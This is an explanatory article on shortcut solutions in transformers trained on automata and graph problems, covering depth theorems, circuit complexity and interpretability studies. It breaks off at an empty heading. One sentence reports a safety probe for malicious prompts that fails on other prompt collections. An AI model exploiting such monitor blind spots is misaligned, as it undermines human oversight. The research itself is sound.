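# Shortcut solutions in transformers trained on automata, graph search and shortest paths

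## What is a shortcut, and why would a transformer use one?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models, sends its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which runs once per pass however long the input is. Many tasks have textbook solutions whose number of steps grows with the input. For example, a program that tracks a machine through a thousand instructions makes a thousand updates, and a program that looks for a route on a road map works outwards one junction at a time. Transformers with sixteen layers or fewer still learn some of these tasks, and researchers call the solutions they learn shortcuts. Some shortcuts are exact algorithms that do the same work in fewer successive stages. Others are rules that give right answers only on inputs resembling the training data. Right answers alone do not show which kind a network has learned, so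 anyone who claims that it contains a search or an inference procedure needs further evidence.

### Layers and sequential steps

A transformer first turns each symbol of its input (each token, in a language model) into a vector and adds a second vector that marks the symbol's position. Each layer then uses attention to move information between positions. For each position, attention scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Attention is called "hard" when nearly all the weight falls on one position, which in effect copies the information there, and "soft" when the weight is spread over many positions. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

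The feedforward part then processes each position separately. In the original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), it consists of two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them. The weights are the same at every position but differ between layers.

A transformer processes all positions in parallel within each layer, but the layers run in order. A result from layer 3 can affect layer 4 but never layer 2, so in a single pass, a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one can't be longer than the number of layers. A transformer can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result as an output token, which becomes input on the next pass. These written steps are called a scratchpad, or chain of thought.

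A layer is a coarse unit of depth because several elementary operations happen inside it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts operations that take at most two inputs each. On this count, a sum over $T$ positions takes $\log_2 T$ successive steps, because the additions can run as a tree. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the paper gives an upper bound of $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ steps in one pass, or 11,662 at the longest input. Doubling the input adds only 20 steps to the bound. In a recurrent network, which carries a state from each position to the next, the corresponding bound grows in proportion to $T$. The difficulty for a transformer is therefore that its depth barely grows as the task gets longer.

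### Automata and graphs

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this mismatch with semiautomata, a very plain model of step-by-step computation. A semiautomaton has a finite set of states $Q$, a finite set of input symbols $\Sigma$, and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state from the current state and the current symbol:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

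A lamp with a push-button is a semiautomaton with two states, on and off, and two input symbols, "press" and "leave alone". A semiautomaton with outputs attached to its states is an ordinary finite automaton, the kind of machine that can match regular expressions.

Simulating a semiautomaton at length $T$ means producing the correct states $q_1, \ldots, q_T$ for every input sequence of that length. A recurrent network can do this by applying $\delta$ once per symbol. A transformer with $T$ layers could imitate it, with layer $t$ performing update $t$. But Liu and colleagues point out that in practice inputs run to thousands of tokens, while transformers can have as few as six layers.

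Graph problems raise the same difficulty. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs. In a directed graph, each edge runs one way. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next, and two nodes are connected if some path runs between them. A shortest path between two nodes is one with the fewest edges, and the distance between them is that number. The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two connected nodes. For example, eight nodes in a chain have diameter 7, but if seven of them are instead each joined only to the eighth, the diameter is 2.

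Breadth-first search visits all neighbours of the start node, then all unvisited neighbours of those, and so on in rings of growing distance. When it first reaches the goal, it has found a shortest path. Depth-first search follows one path until it can go no further, backs up to the last node with an untried edge, and continues from there. If a finite graph contains a path to the goal, depth-first search will find one, though often not a shortest one. A network that searched one breadth-first ring per layer would miss every goal more steps away than it has layers.

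### Parity, worked three ways

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. This is the lamp example again, with 1 for pressing the button and 0 for leaving it alone. Take the string 10110101, with the lamp initially off (state 0).

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
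| State after this bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The sequential solution fills in the row of states from left to right. It makes eight updates, and none can start before the previous one ends.

Pairwise combination treats each bit as an instruction, "flip" or "keep", and merges neighbouring instructions in pairs. Two flips make a keep, and a flip and a keep make a flip. The eight instructions become four (flip, keep, flip, flip), then two (flip, keep), then one (flip), which turns the starting 0 into a 1. This takes three rounds, and all the merges within a round can happen at once. The method is called an associative scan because it relies on associativity, which means that the grouping of the merges does not affect the result. To get all eight states and not just the last, every position in each round merges its own block with the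 block that ends just before it. After three rounds, each position's block covers everything up to that position. A string of 1,024 bits needs ten rounds.

The trick used for parity works for any semiautomaton, because each input symbol acts as a function from states to states, and composition of functions is associative. Liu and colleagues used this to prove that depth of order $\log T$ suffices for every semiautomaton.

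Counting the 1s is shorter still, because one layer is enough for strings of any length. An attention head at position 8 that gives equal weight to all eight positions outputs the average of the bits, 5/8. Together with the position, this fixes the count at 5, and the feedforward part can map odd counts to 1 and even counts to 0. The other positions do the same simultaneously, so the row of states is the row of counts "mod 2", the remainder after division by two. The layer may have to grow with the string, though, because the feedforward part has to give the right output for every count from 0 to $T$. In the construction of Liu and colleagues, its number of units rises with $T$ unless some of them compute a periodic function such as a sine.

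Counting also works only because the order of the flips does not matter in parity. A memory cell that holds the last symbol written to it is just as small a machine, but which symbol came last cannot be determined by counting them.

The three methods give the same answer for every string, but their intermediate results differ. One computes the current state, another the combined effect of a block, and the third the number of ones.

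### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Pairwise combination and counting are *computational* shortcuts. They reproduce $T$ sequential steps with a depth that grows more slowly than $T$, and they can be exactly correct.

Elsewhere in machine learning the word usually has a less flattering sense. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions. These are *statistical* shortcuts, which rest on a correlation that does not hold in general. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that does well on held-out pictures from its usual source and fails on pictures of cows at home. It also states the idea as an inequality. Let $\theta_s$ be the shortcut solution and $\theta^*$ the solution with the lowest loss over the training distribution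 and a second distribution together. Then $\theta_s$ performs well on the training distribution, but on the second one

$$L_{\text{out}}(\theta_s) \gg L_{\text{out}}(\theta^*).$$

The comparison with $\theta^*$ is useful, because a high loss on new data might only mean that the new data are hard.

Suppose the last bit of every string in a parity training set happens to equal the string's parity. The rule "copy the last bit" then gives the right answer on every training string and on new strings from the same source, such as 10110101, which has five ones. It gives the wrong answer on 10110111, which has six. Only out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different distribution than the training data, can expose the mistake. Copying the last bit also takes very few layers, so a low layer count doesn't show that a model has learned an exact algorithm.

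A shortcut can be both computational and statistical. A network may learn to count and then learn the "mod 2" step only for counts that were common in training. Liu and colleagues found that trained networks failed on rare counts and concluded that a partly learned computational shortcut can be a statistical one.

The formal definition covers only the computational sense. For each length $T$, let $f_T$ be a network that simulates a given semiautomaton at that length. The sequence of networks is a shortcut if the depth of $f_T$ is $o(T)$, which means that depth divided by $T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows. Depths of $\sqrt{T}$, $\log T$ or a constant qualify, but a depth of $T/2$ does not. Strictly, the definition applies to a family of networks and not to a single trained one. In experiments, a network counts as a shortcut if it has far fewer layers than the task has steps and still gets the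 answers right.

If depth were the only criterion, some useless solutions would count as shortcuts. With no limit on width (the number of units side by side in a layer), a network of constant depth could store a table of answers for all possible inputs, which would need 256 entries for eight bits and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. A less extreme version splits an input of length $T$ into blocks of $\sqrt{T}$ symbols and uses each of $\sqrt{T}$ layers to look up one block. Liu and colleagues therefore focus on shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially in $T$ and in the numbers of states and symbols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restrict the size of their circuits for the same reason.

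The restriction matters only for long inputs. With a hundred bits, ten layers could each handle a block of ten, which has 1,024 possible values. If ten thousand bits are split into blocks of a hundred, each block has $2^{100}$ possible values. So the asymptotic argument against lookup by blocks does not, by itself, rule out such lookup in a small network trained on short strings.

Transformers use shortcuts mainly because they have too few layers to work step by step. If $T$ is much larger than the number of layers, no setting of the weights can perform all $T$ updates at one per layer, so training can succeed only by finding another solution. Training also does not directly favor exact shortcuts over statistical ones, because two solutions that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss on that data.

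### Tools for looking inside

Different methods can produce identical answers, so researchers also examine a network's activations, the vectors it computes between input and output. Three tools are common in this work.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity, such as the number of ones so far, from the activations at one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several demonstrations of this. In one, a property had the same value in every example the models were trained on, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. Probes can also pick up statistical shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious prompts in a small Gemma 3 model reached 98.8% accuracy on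 data like its training set, but 7.5% and 11.9% on two other collections of malicious prompts.

Activation patching is an intervention, which *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt, and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching can show that an activation affects the output, but only for the chosen pair of prompts, and it does not by itself identify the algorithm the model uses.

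The direction of the patch also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Inserting an activation from a correct run into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Replacing an activation in a correct run with one from a corrupted run tests whether the original is necessary. If the answer needs two components at once, repairing either one alone does nothing, while damaging either one breaks the answer. If either component can stand in for the other, repairing one is enough to restore the answer and damaging one does not break it, so a component the model normally uses may look unimportant.

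Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the method. The researcher first states which parts of the network compute which quantities. An algorithm then replaces activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs, wherever the explanation implies that the swap is harmless, and measures how much of the performance remains. Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. In their explanation, one attention head computes the proportion of opening parentheses, much like the averaging step in the parity example. The complete explanation preserved 72% of the performance, where 100% is the intact model and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. Less detailed versions preserved 84% and 88%, so the explanation was roughly right but wrong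 in some details.

A high score does not prove that an explanation is true, although a low score is evidence that it is false or incomplete. Suppose a researcher studying the counting solution for eight-bit strings proposes that the attention head outputs the string's parity, when it actually outputs the number of ones. Causal scrubbing would swap the head's output on a string with three ones for its output on a string with five. The feedforward part maps both counts to "odd", so the answer stays right and the false explanation passes the test. A linear probe on the same head could recover the count.

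## How can a few layers do the work of many automaton steps?

In most automata the order of the inputs matters, so counting alone is not enough. Liu and colleagues prove four theorems about how much depth a transformer needs to simulate an automaton. The first three construct weights with which a transformer outputs the correct state after each of $T$ inputs. The fourth proves a limit on what a transformer can achieve with any choice of weights.

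| Theorem | Semiautomata | Depth | Attention width | Feedforward width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | $O(\log T)$ | $O(n)$ | $O(n^2)$ |
| 2 | solvable | $O(n^2 \log n)$ | $2^{O(n \log n)}$ | $n^{O(2^n)} + 2^{O(n \log n)} \cdot T$ |
| 3 | a line of $n$ positions with walls | 2 | $O(n)$ | $O(T)$ |
| 4 | non-solvable | not constant, unless $\mathsf{TC}^0 = \mathsf{NC}^1$ | any polynomial in $T$ | any polynomial in $T$ |

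Here $n$ is the number of states, and $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". Attention width is the combined size of the outputs of a layer's heads. The theorems are about a slightly simplified transformer, which leaves out the usual rescaling of activations between layers and computes with numbers of about $\log T$ bits.

### Composing moves instead of tracking states

A walker starts at position 0 on a line with positions 0, 1 and 2. Each input is either L (one step left) or R (one step right). A wall at each end blocks any step that would leave the line, so R at position 2 changes nothing.

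Each move is a map from positions to positions, written as three digits that give the destinations of 0, 1 and 2, in that order. R is 122 and L is 001. Following each position through both moves gives the map for "L, then R". Position 0 stays at 0 and then goes to 1, position 1 goes to 0 and then to 1, and position 2 goes to 1 and then to 2, so the map is 112. "R, then L" gives 011, so the order matters.

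The network in Theorem 1 stores these maps rather than the walker's position. Suppose the moves are L R L R R L L R.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | L | R | L | R | R | L | L | R |
| Map of the move | 001 | 122 | 001 | 122 | 122 | 001 | 001 | 122 |
| After layer 1 | 000 | 112 | 011 | 112 | 222 | 011 | 000 | 112 |
| After layer 2 | 000 | 111 | 000 | 112 | 222 | 111 | 000 | 111 |
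| After layer 3 | 000 | 111 | 000 | 111 | 222 | 111 | 000 | 111 |
| Walker's position | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In layer 1, each step composes its map with the map from one step back. In layer 2, it composes the result with the result from two steps back, and in layer 3 with the result from four steps back. The construction adds padding before step 1, whose map is 000, "go to the starting position", so the first few columns reach their final values in earlier layers.

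The merges that lead to step 8 form a tree. Layer 1 turns the eight moves into four maps, one for each pair: 112, 112, 011 and 112. Layer 2 composes the first two maps into 112, for moves 1 to 4, and the last two into 111, for moves 5 to 8. Layer 3 composes 112 with 111 and gets 111, so the eight moves send the walker to position 1 from any starting point. In general, the final position depends on the starting state, and the network reads the entry for that state from the final map.

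Each layer needs two attention heads. One attends to its own position and the other to an earlier position, at a distance that doubles with each layer (1, 2, 4 and so on). The construction represents each position as a point on a circle, so looking back a fixed distance is a rotation by a fixed angle. As the sequence length $T$ grows, neighbouring points move closer together, and the weights must grow roughly in proportion to $T$ to keep attention on a single position.

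The feedforward part then composes the two maps. With three states there are 27 maps, so a table of all possible pairs would need 729 entries. The construction uses nine tests instead. For each state, it checks where the earlier map sends that state and uses the answer to select one entry of the later map. With $n$ states this takes about $n^2$ units, while the table would need $n^{2n}$ entries.

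The network has $\log_2 T$ layers, rounded up, and stores $2n + 2$ numbers at each position in the sequence. A thousand moves on the three-position line take ten layers and eight numbers per sequence position, and doubling the number of moves adds one layer.

### Counters, memory cells and cascades

A depth of $\log T$ still grows with the input length, but Theorem 2 extends the constant depth of the parity solution to a large class of automata. The theorem relies on a 1965 result by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes that a chain of simpler machines can reproduce any finite automaton. For the automata in Theorem 2, the chain needs only two kinds of machine.

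One part is a modular counter, which adds up its inputs and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. A single layer can compute this the same way it computes parity. The other part is a resettable memory. Each input either replaces the stored value or leaves it unchanged, so the memory's state is the last value stored.

A memory cell also takes one layer, but it needs hard attention, whereas the counter needs soft attention. The head gives position $j$ a score of $j/T$ and subtracts 1 if the input there was "leave alone". Suppose the five inputs are "store 3", "leave alone", "store 1", "leave alone", "leave alone". The scores are 0.2, −0.6, 0.6, −0.2 and 0. The third position scores highest, so the head copies its value, 1. Only "store" inputs score above zero, and later ones score higher, so the head finds the latest one however long ago it was. Multiplying the scores by a large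 constant gives the highest-scoring position nearly all of the attention.

Krohn and Rhodes join the component machines in a cascade. The first machine reads only the original input. Each later machine reads that input and the states of all the machines before it, so no machine depends on a later one.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a car on a circular road that can advance or reverse its direction. Say the road has 12 positions and the car starts at 0, facing clockwise. It advances by 5, reverses, advances by 2, reverses again and advances by 6. The order matters because "advance, reverse" and "reverse, advance" leave the car in different places. But the car's direction depends only on whether the number of reversals so far is odd or even, which a mod-2 counter can track. Once the direction at each step is known, the moves can be written as +5, −2 and +6, which a mod-12 counter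 adds to get 9. The general version of this construction takes four layers: one for each counter, one to translate the moves and one to translate the result back.

Memory cells handle moves that erase information. If the push-button lamp from the parity example also has an "off" switch, its state is the parity of the presses since the last "off". A counter computes the running total of presses at each step, a memory cell retrieves the total at the latest "off", and the difference between the two, mod 2, gives the lamp's state.

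For $n$ states, the cascade may contain up to $2^n$ machines, but they fit into at most $n$ levels, and the machines on each level run in parallel. The depth does not depend on $T$ because the number of levels does not.

Whether counters and memory cells suffice depends on the moves that permute the states. These moves lose no information, and together with all their combinations they form a group. Finite groups break down into "simple" groups much as whole numbers break down into primes. A finite group is solvable if each of these simple groups is a counter modulo a prime. For example, the six permutations of three objects break down into a mod-3 counter and a mod-2 counter, and the 24 permutations of four objects into one mod-3 counter and three mod-2 counters. A semiautomaton is solvable if all the permutation groups in its cascade are solvable.

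A constant-depth network can still be deep. The proof bounds the depth by $3n^2 \log_2 n + 7n$ layers, or about 64 for three states, and the tree of Theorem 1 needs fewer than that for any input of up to $2^{63}$ symbols. Width is a bigger problem because, although it grows only in proportion to $T$, the bound contains the term $n^{2^n}$, which is $10^{1024}$ for ten states. As a function of the number of states, this far exceeds the polynomial limit on width that Liu and colleagues set for interesting shortcuts. The theorem shows that the depth for a solvable automaton need not grow with $T$, but it gives a network of practical size only when the cascade is short, as it is for the car.

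### Finding the nearest wall

The general method works poorly for the line with walls, because a longer line needs a longer cascade. Theorem 3 gives a special solution that uses two attention layers, however long the line or input is.

Without walls, the walker's position would be a running total, with +1 for R and −1 for L. Walls can make the two differ, because a blocked step changes the total but not the position. In the worked example, the totals and positions are as follows.

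| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | L | R | L | R | R | L | L | R |
| Running total | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Walker's position | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is off by one from the first step on. If one knew when the walker last stood at a wall, and which wall it was, one could correct the total by starting from that wall and adding up only the moves since.

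The totals contain this information. We can find it by going back from the last step until the stretch contains as many different totals as the line has positions, which is three here. This gives steps 5 to 8, with totals 1, 0, −1 and 0. The lowest total, at step 7, comes after the highest, at step 5, so the walker was at the left wall at step 7. It then moved one step right, to position 1, which is correct. If the highest total had come later, the walker would have been at the right wall at that step.

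Steps 5 to 7 show why this works. The total falls by 2, to its lowest value in the stretch. Because the line is only two steps long, the walker must end at the left wall wherever it began. Blocked steps do not change this. A step blocked on the left means the walker is already at the left wall, and a step blocked on the right only leaves it further left than the total indicates.

In the transformer, the first attention layer computes the totals. The second has up to $2(n-1)$ heads, each of which finds the latest earlier step whose total differs from the current one by a fixed amount (−1, +1, −2 and so on). This is the same as the memory lookup, except that the value a head searches for depends on the current position. The feedforward part then identifies the wall and computes the answer.

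The "2" in the theorem counts only attention layers. The last feedforward part has to compare the results of all these heads, and it needs either about $\log n$ layers of its own or a width that grows exponentially with $n$, unless the architecture includes an operation for taking a maximum.

### Where constant depth runs out

Theorem 4 uses two classes from circuit complexity, the study of how large and how deep a network of logic gates must be to solve a problem. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains the problems that AND, OR and NOT gates, each with a fixed number of inputs, can solve with a depth of order $\log T$ and a number of gates polynomial in $T$. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ also allows polynomially many gates, but the depth must stay constant as $T$ grows. Its gates may have any number of inputs, and it adds gates that output the majority value of their inputs.

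A majority gate in effect counts its inputs, and soft attention also counts in a single step. A transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and numbers of about $\log T$ bits can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Everything in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is also in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Most researchers believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

One example of a non-solvable automaton tracks a ball under one of five cups. Its state is the ball's location. Each input shuffles the cups by an even permutation, one that an even number of swaps can produce, such as moving three cups round in a circle.

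A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 explains why this is hard. Someone can perform a shuffle $a$, then a shuffle $b$, then the reverse of $a$, then the reverse of $b$. If they leave out $a$ and its reverse, $b$ and its reverse cancel, and the cups end where they began. The same happens if they leave out $b$ and its reverse. The cups can end up in a new order only if both shuffles are present, so the sequence acts as an AND gate whose output is "shuffled" or "not shuffled", and negation is even easier to build.

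With five cups, one can choose $a$ and $b$ so that the result is a shuffle that can be used in another gate, which allows gates to be nested to any depth. In a solvable group, repeated nesting eventually leaves every cup in place. Each level of nesting makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of depth $\log_2 T$ becomes a sequence of about $T^2$ shuffles, which is still polynomial. Any method that can track the cups can therefore evaluate any circuit in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. If a transformer of constant depth and polynomial width could track them, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ would be the same class.

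A semiautomaton with only five states can be non-solvable. Liu and colleagues remark that the smallest has 60 states, which is a slip, or at least true only of a special case. The even permutations of five objects form the group $A_5$, which has 60 elements and is the smallest non-solvable group. A machine that records the complete arrangement of the cups needs 60 states, one for each element, while a machine that records only where the ball is needs five. The five-state machine's moves generate the same group, so it is non-solvable too.

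The machine needs at least five states, because four states have only 24 permutations and every group of them is solvable. Tracking one ball is also no easier for a transformer than tracking the complete arrangement of cups, because five copies of the five-state machine side by side, each with the ball under a different cup at the start, give that arrangement with five times the width and no extra depth.

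The limit applies only as $T$ grows. For any fixed length Theorem 1 still holds, and ten layers are enough for 1,024 shuffles.

### One set of weights for every length

Theorem 1 gives a different network for each input length $T$, since the network's weights depend on $T$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, object that this leaves open whether any single transformer can handle inputs of all lengths. They also object that the construction omits residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output in standard transformers, and uses an unusual way of marking positions.

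Merrill and Sabharwal's own construction avoids all three problems. It recognises any regular language, meaning any set of strings that some finite automaton accepts, with one fixed set of weights. The transformer is "looped", so it runs the same block of eight layers $\log_2 T$ times (rounded up) and then nine final layers. Reusing the same weights is hard because each round merges different positions, and the block has to work out which ones take part. For this, Merrill and Sabharwal first prove that seven layers can divide small whole numbers with remainder. The block must also erase its old results, because residual connections only add to what is already there.

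For 1,024 symbols this comes to 89 layers, against ten in Theorem 1. If the layers may have different weights, the number falls to $4\lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 5$, or 45, where the brackets mean rounding up. The result is also narrower because the network only accepts or rejects the whole string and does not output every state along the way. The proof assumes idealised attention that falls entirely on the highest-scoring positions.

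The formula also gives the longest string that a network with a given number of layers is guaranteed to handle. This is 64 symbols for 32 layers and 262,144 symbols for 80 layers. The paper's introduction gives 107 symbols for 32 layers, but that figure ignores the rounding.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for deciding whether two nodes of a graph are connected, and they compare adding layers with widening the network or adding a scratchpad. A fixed-depth transformer stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if its width is polynomial in $T$, or if it has a scratchpad of only about $\log T$ tokens. A logarithmic number of layers is enough for the cups, but neither of these alternatives is if $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ. Even logarithmic depth is not enough to evaluate arbitrary logic circuits, for example, unless every problem solvable in polynomial time also has a fast parallel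 algorithm.

### Does training find these solutions?

All the constructions show only that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error. None of these theorems implies that training will reach such weights.

Training may have trouble finding these shortcuts. Liu and colleagues compare the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to the existence of prime factors, which does not by itself provide a way to find them. Some related problems about automata are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The training data must also single out the right automaton, and there are $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, with just five states and two input symbols. Hardness in the worst case does not rule out success on particular automata, though, and Liu and colleagues had many successes in their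 experiments.

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) analyse how a much simpler network than a transformer, with two layers and no attention, learns to multiply $k$ group elements. They prove that, from very small initial weights, the network learns the task in stages, one basic component of the group at a time. A perfect solution with two layers requires a width of the order of $2^k$. Networks with about $\log k$ layers can avoid this width by multiplying neighbouring elements in pairs, as in the tree above, but Marchetti and colleagues only construct these deeper networks and do not prove a comparable result about how they learn.

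The evidence for transformers is experimental. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers without loops on sequences from $A_5$. For each depth, they recorded the longest sequence length at which the best run was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their construction. Extra width helped much less. Increasing the width of six-layer networks from 128 to 1,024 extends the length only from about 9 to about 30 on the fitted line.

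The match in slope suggests that training found solutions whose depth grows logarithmically with input length. The absolute numbers suggest that these solutions differ from the one in the proof. At 24 layers, the fitted line gives a length of about 310, while the proof's construction guarantees only 16. Because the results are the best of several runs, they may overstate what training usually achieves.

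An automaton may have several shortcuts. For example, a transformer could solve the line with walls by composing maps in a tree or by finding the nearest wall. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their trained networks contain the constructions from their proofs.

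## Which automaton solutions does training find, and where do they fail?

Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 semiautomata to see whether training finds a shortcut. The networks resembled GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and had 1 to 16 layers. The semiautomata included parity, the line with walls, and machines whose moves generate $A_5$ or $S_5$, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Each input was a random sequence of 100 symbols, and the network had to output the state after every symbol.

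For each semiautomaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences from the same distribution. Groups in which the order of the moves matters needed deeper networks, which is consistent with the constructions. Each run used at most a million of the at least $2^{100}$ possible sequences, so the networks can't have memorised whole sequences, although they could have looked up short blocks.

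Taking the best of 20 runs also hides how unreliable the training was. On parity and $S_5$, accuracy varied widely between runs and sometimes fell as training continued. The experiment shows that training can find accurate solutions, but not that it usually does.

The success on $S_5$ is consistent with the lower bound for non-solvable automata, which applies only to sufficiently long sequences and does not specify the length at which a 16-layer network must fail. At length 100, merging moves in pairs takes seven layers, so the deeper networks had more than this method needs. The bound also applies only to exact simulation, whereas the networks reached 99% accuracy.

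Liu and colleagues did not work out which solution most of the networks had learned, but they plotted attention patterns in a few successful ones. In a network for the line with walls, a head in the first layer spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, as a head that computes running totals would. In the fourth layer, one head attended to steps where the walker was at the left wall, and another attended to steps where it was at the right wall. These patterns look a lot like the nearest-wall construction.

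The paper is not quite consistent about what to conclude from these plots. Liu and colleagues write in a figure caption that the construction agrees with the solutions found in practice, but in the main text they make no such claim and add that they could interpret only a few simple models. The main text's position is safer, because an attention pattern shows which positions a head draws on but not what later layers do with the result.

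### Four candidate algorithms

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside the networks more systematically. Their models read a sequence of permutations of three or five objects and give the arrangement after each one. In most of the experiments, they started with Pythia-160M, a twelve-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 900,000 sequences of 100 permutations.

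They listed four algorithms that a transformer might use. The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer. The parallel algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, regardless of sequence length. The associative algorithm merges neighbouring permutations in pairs, as in the tree of maps for the walker.

The fourth, the parity-associative algorithm, uses the fact that every permutation is even or odd, depending on the number of swaps needed to produce it. The final arrangement is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations. A transformer can find this parity by counting, just as it can find the state of the push-button lamp. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible arrangements, from six to three for three objects and from 120 to 60 for five. The algorithm counts in the first few layers and works out the rest of the answer by merging permutations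 in pairs.

Li and colleagues then derived a "signature" for each algorithm, meaning the results that patching and probing should give if a model uses it. For an input of eight moves, for example, they run the model on the clean input and on a corrupted copy with a different first move. During the corrupted run, they restore the clean activations at the first few positions in one layer. The signature is the number of positions they have to restore before the model gives the clean answer again.

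If the model merges in pairs, this number doubles with each layer. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at position 1, so restoring that position is enough. After one layer, the last position will draw on the blocks that end at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8. The changed move is in the block that ends at position 2, so the experimenters have to restore the first two positions. After two layers, it is in the block that ends at position 4, so they have to restore the first four. After three layers, the last position contains the combined effect of all eight moves, and restoring the first seven positions does nothing.

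| Algorithm | Positions to restore after 0, 1, 2 and 3 layers | States that a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1, 2, 3, 4 | a fixed number more with each layer |
| Parallel | 1 until the answer is ready, then all 8 | all, after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | twice as many with each layer |
| Parity-associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 if the new first move has the same parity as the old one; otherwise all 8 once parity is ready | twice as many with each layer, but parity for all sequences within a few layers |

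The last row splits because the count of odd permutations reaches the final position early. If the new first move changes the parity, the final position soon holds the wrong parity, and restoring a shorter prefix corrects the rest of the answer but not the parity. Averaged over many inputs, there should be a region where patching restores about half of the clean answer.

### Two mechanisms in the trained models

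Each trained model had either the associative signatures or the parity-associative signatures. Both groups appeared for three objects and for five, and each model's patching and probing results always matched the same group. Changing only the order of the training data could change which group a model ended up in.

Other results support this division. When Li and colleagues patched parity-associative models in the region where they expected half-restored answers, the answers had the wrong parity. In parity-associative models for three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct arrangement a probability of one third. That probability fits activations that contain only the parity, because three arrangements share each parity.

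The attention heads also differed between the two kinds of model. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it put significantly more weight on odd permutations than on even ones. In parity-associative models, the top scores were 90% for three objects and 84% for five. In associative models, no head scored above 6%. After heavy filtering, the attention in associative models formed a tree that reached further back with each layer. The tree had redundant and crossing edges, though, and Li and colleagues suspect that it is several overlaid trees.

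They found no sign of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. A twelve-layer model that applies one permutation per layer can't apply 100 of them, so the sequential algorithm's absence is expected. It is more surprising that the parallel one is missing, at least for three objects. The six permutations of three objects have the same structure as the car on a circular road with three positions, and a twelve-layer model had room for the car's two counters. The parity-associative models seem to have learned only the first counter. They count to get the parity, which corresponds to the car's direction, but then merge permutations in pairs instead of counting again.

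Li and colleagues stress that the signatures are necessary but not sufficient. A model that merges in pairs must show the associative pattern, but another mechanism might show it too. The evidence is still stronger than the attention plots for the line with walls, because patching shows that the activations affect the answer and the predictions distinguish between named alternatives.

Associative and parity-associative models were both nearly perfect on sequences up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, but parity-associative models generally failed sooner. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In associative models, this happened at the same length for the arrangement and its parity. Parity-associative models still gave the right parity after they began getting the arrangement wrong.

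In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then on the first 25, 50 and 100. All five mastered sequences of 25, but only the two that learned the associative algorithm could handle sequences of 50 before being trained on them. The other three had learned the parity-associative algorithm.

Pairwise merging may explain the abrupt failures. Seven rounds of merging cover 128 permutations, and an eighth would need another layer with its own weights. Sequences of 100 need only seven rounds, so training on them doesn't reward learning those weights, even if the network has layers left.

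### What decides between the mechanisms

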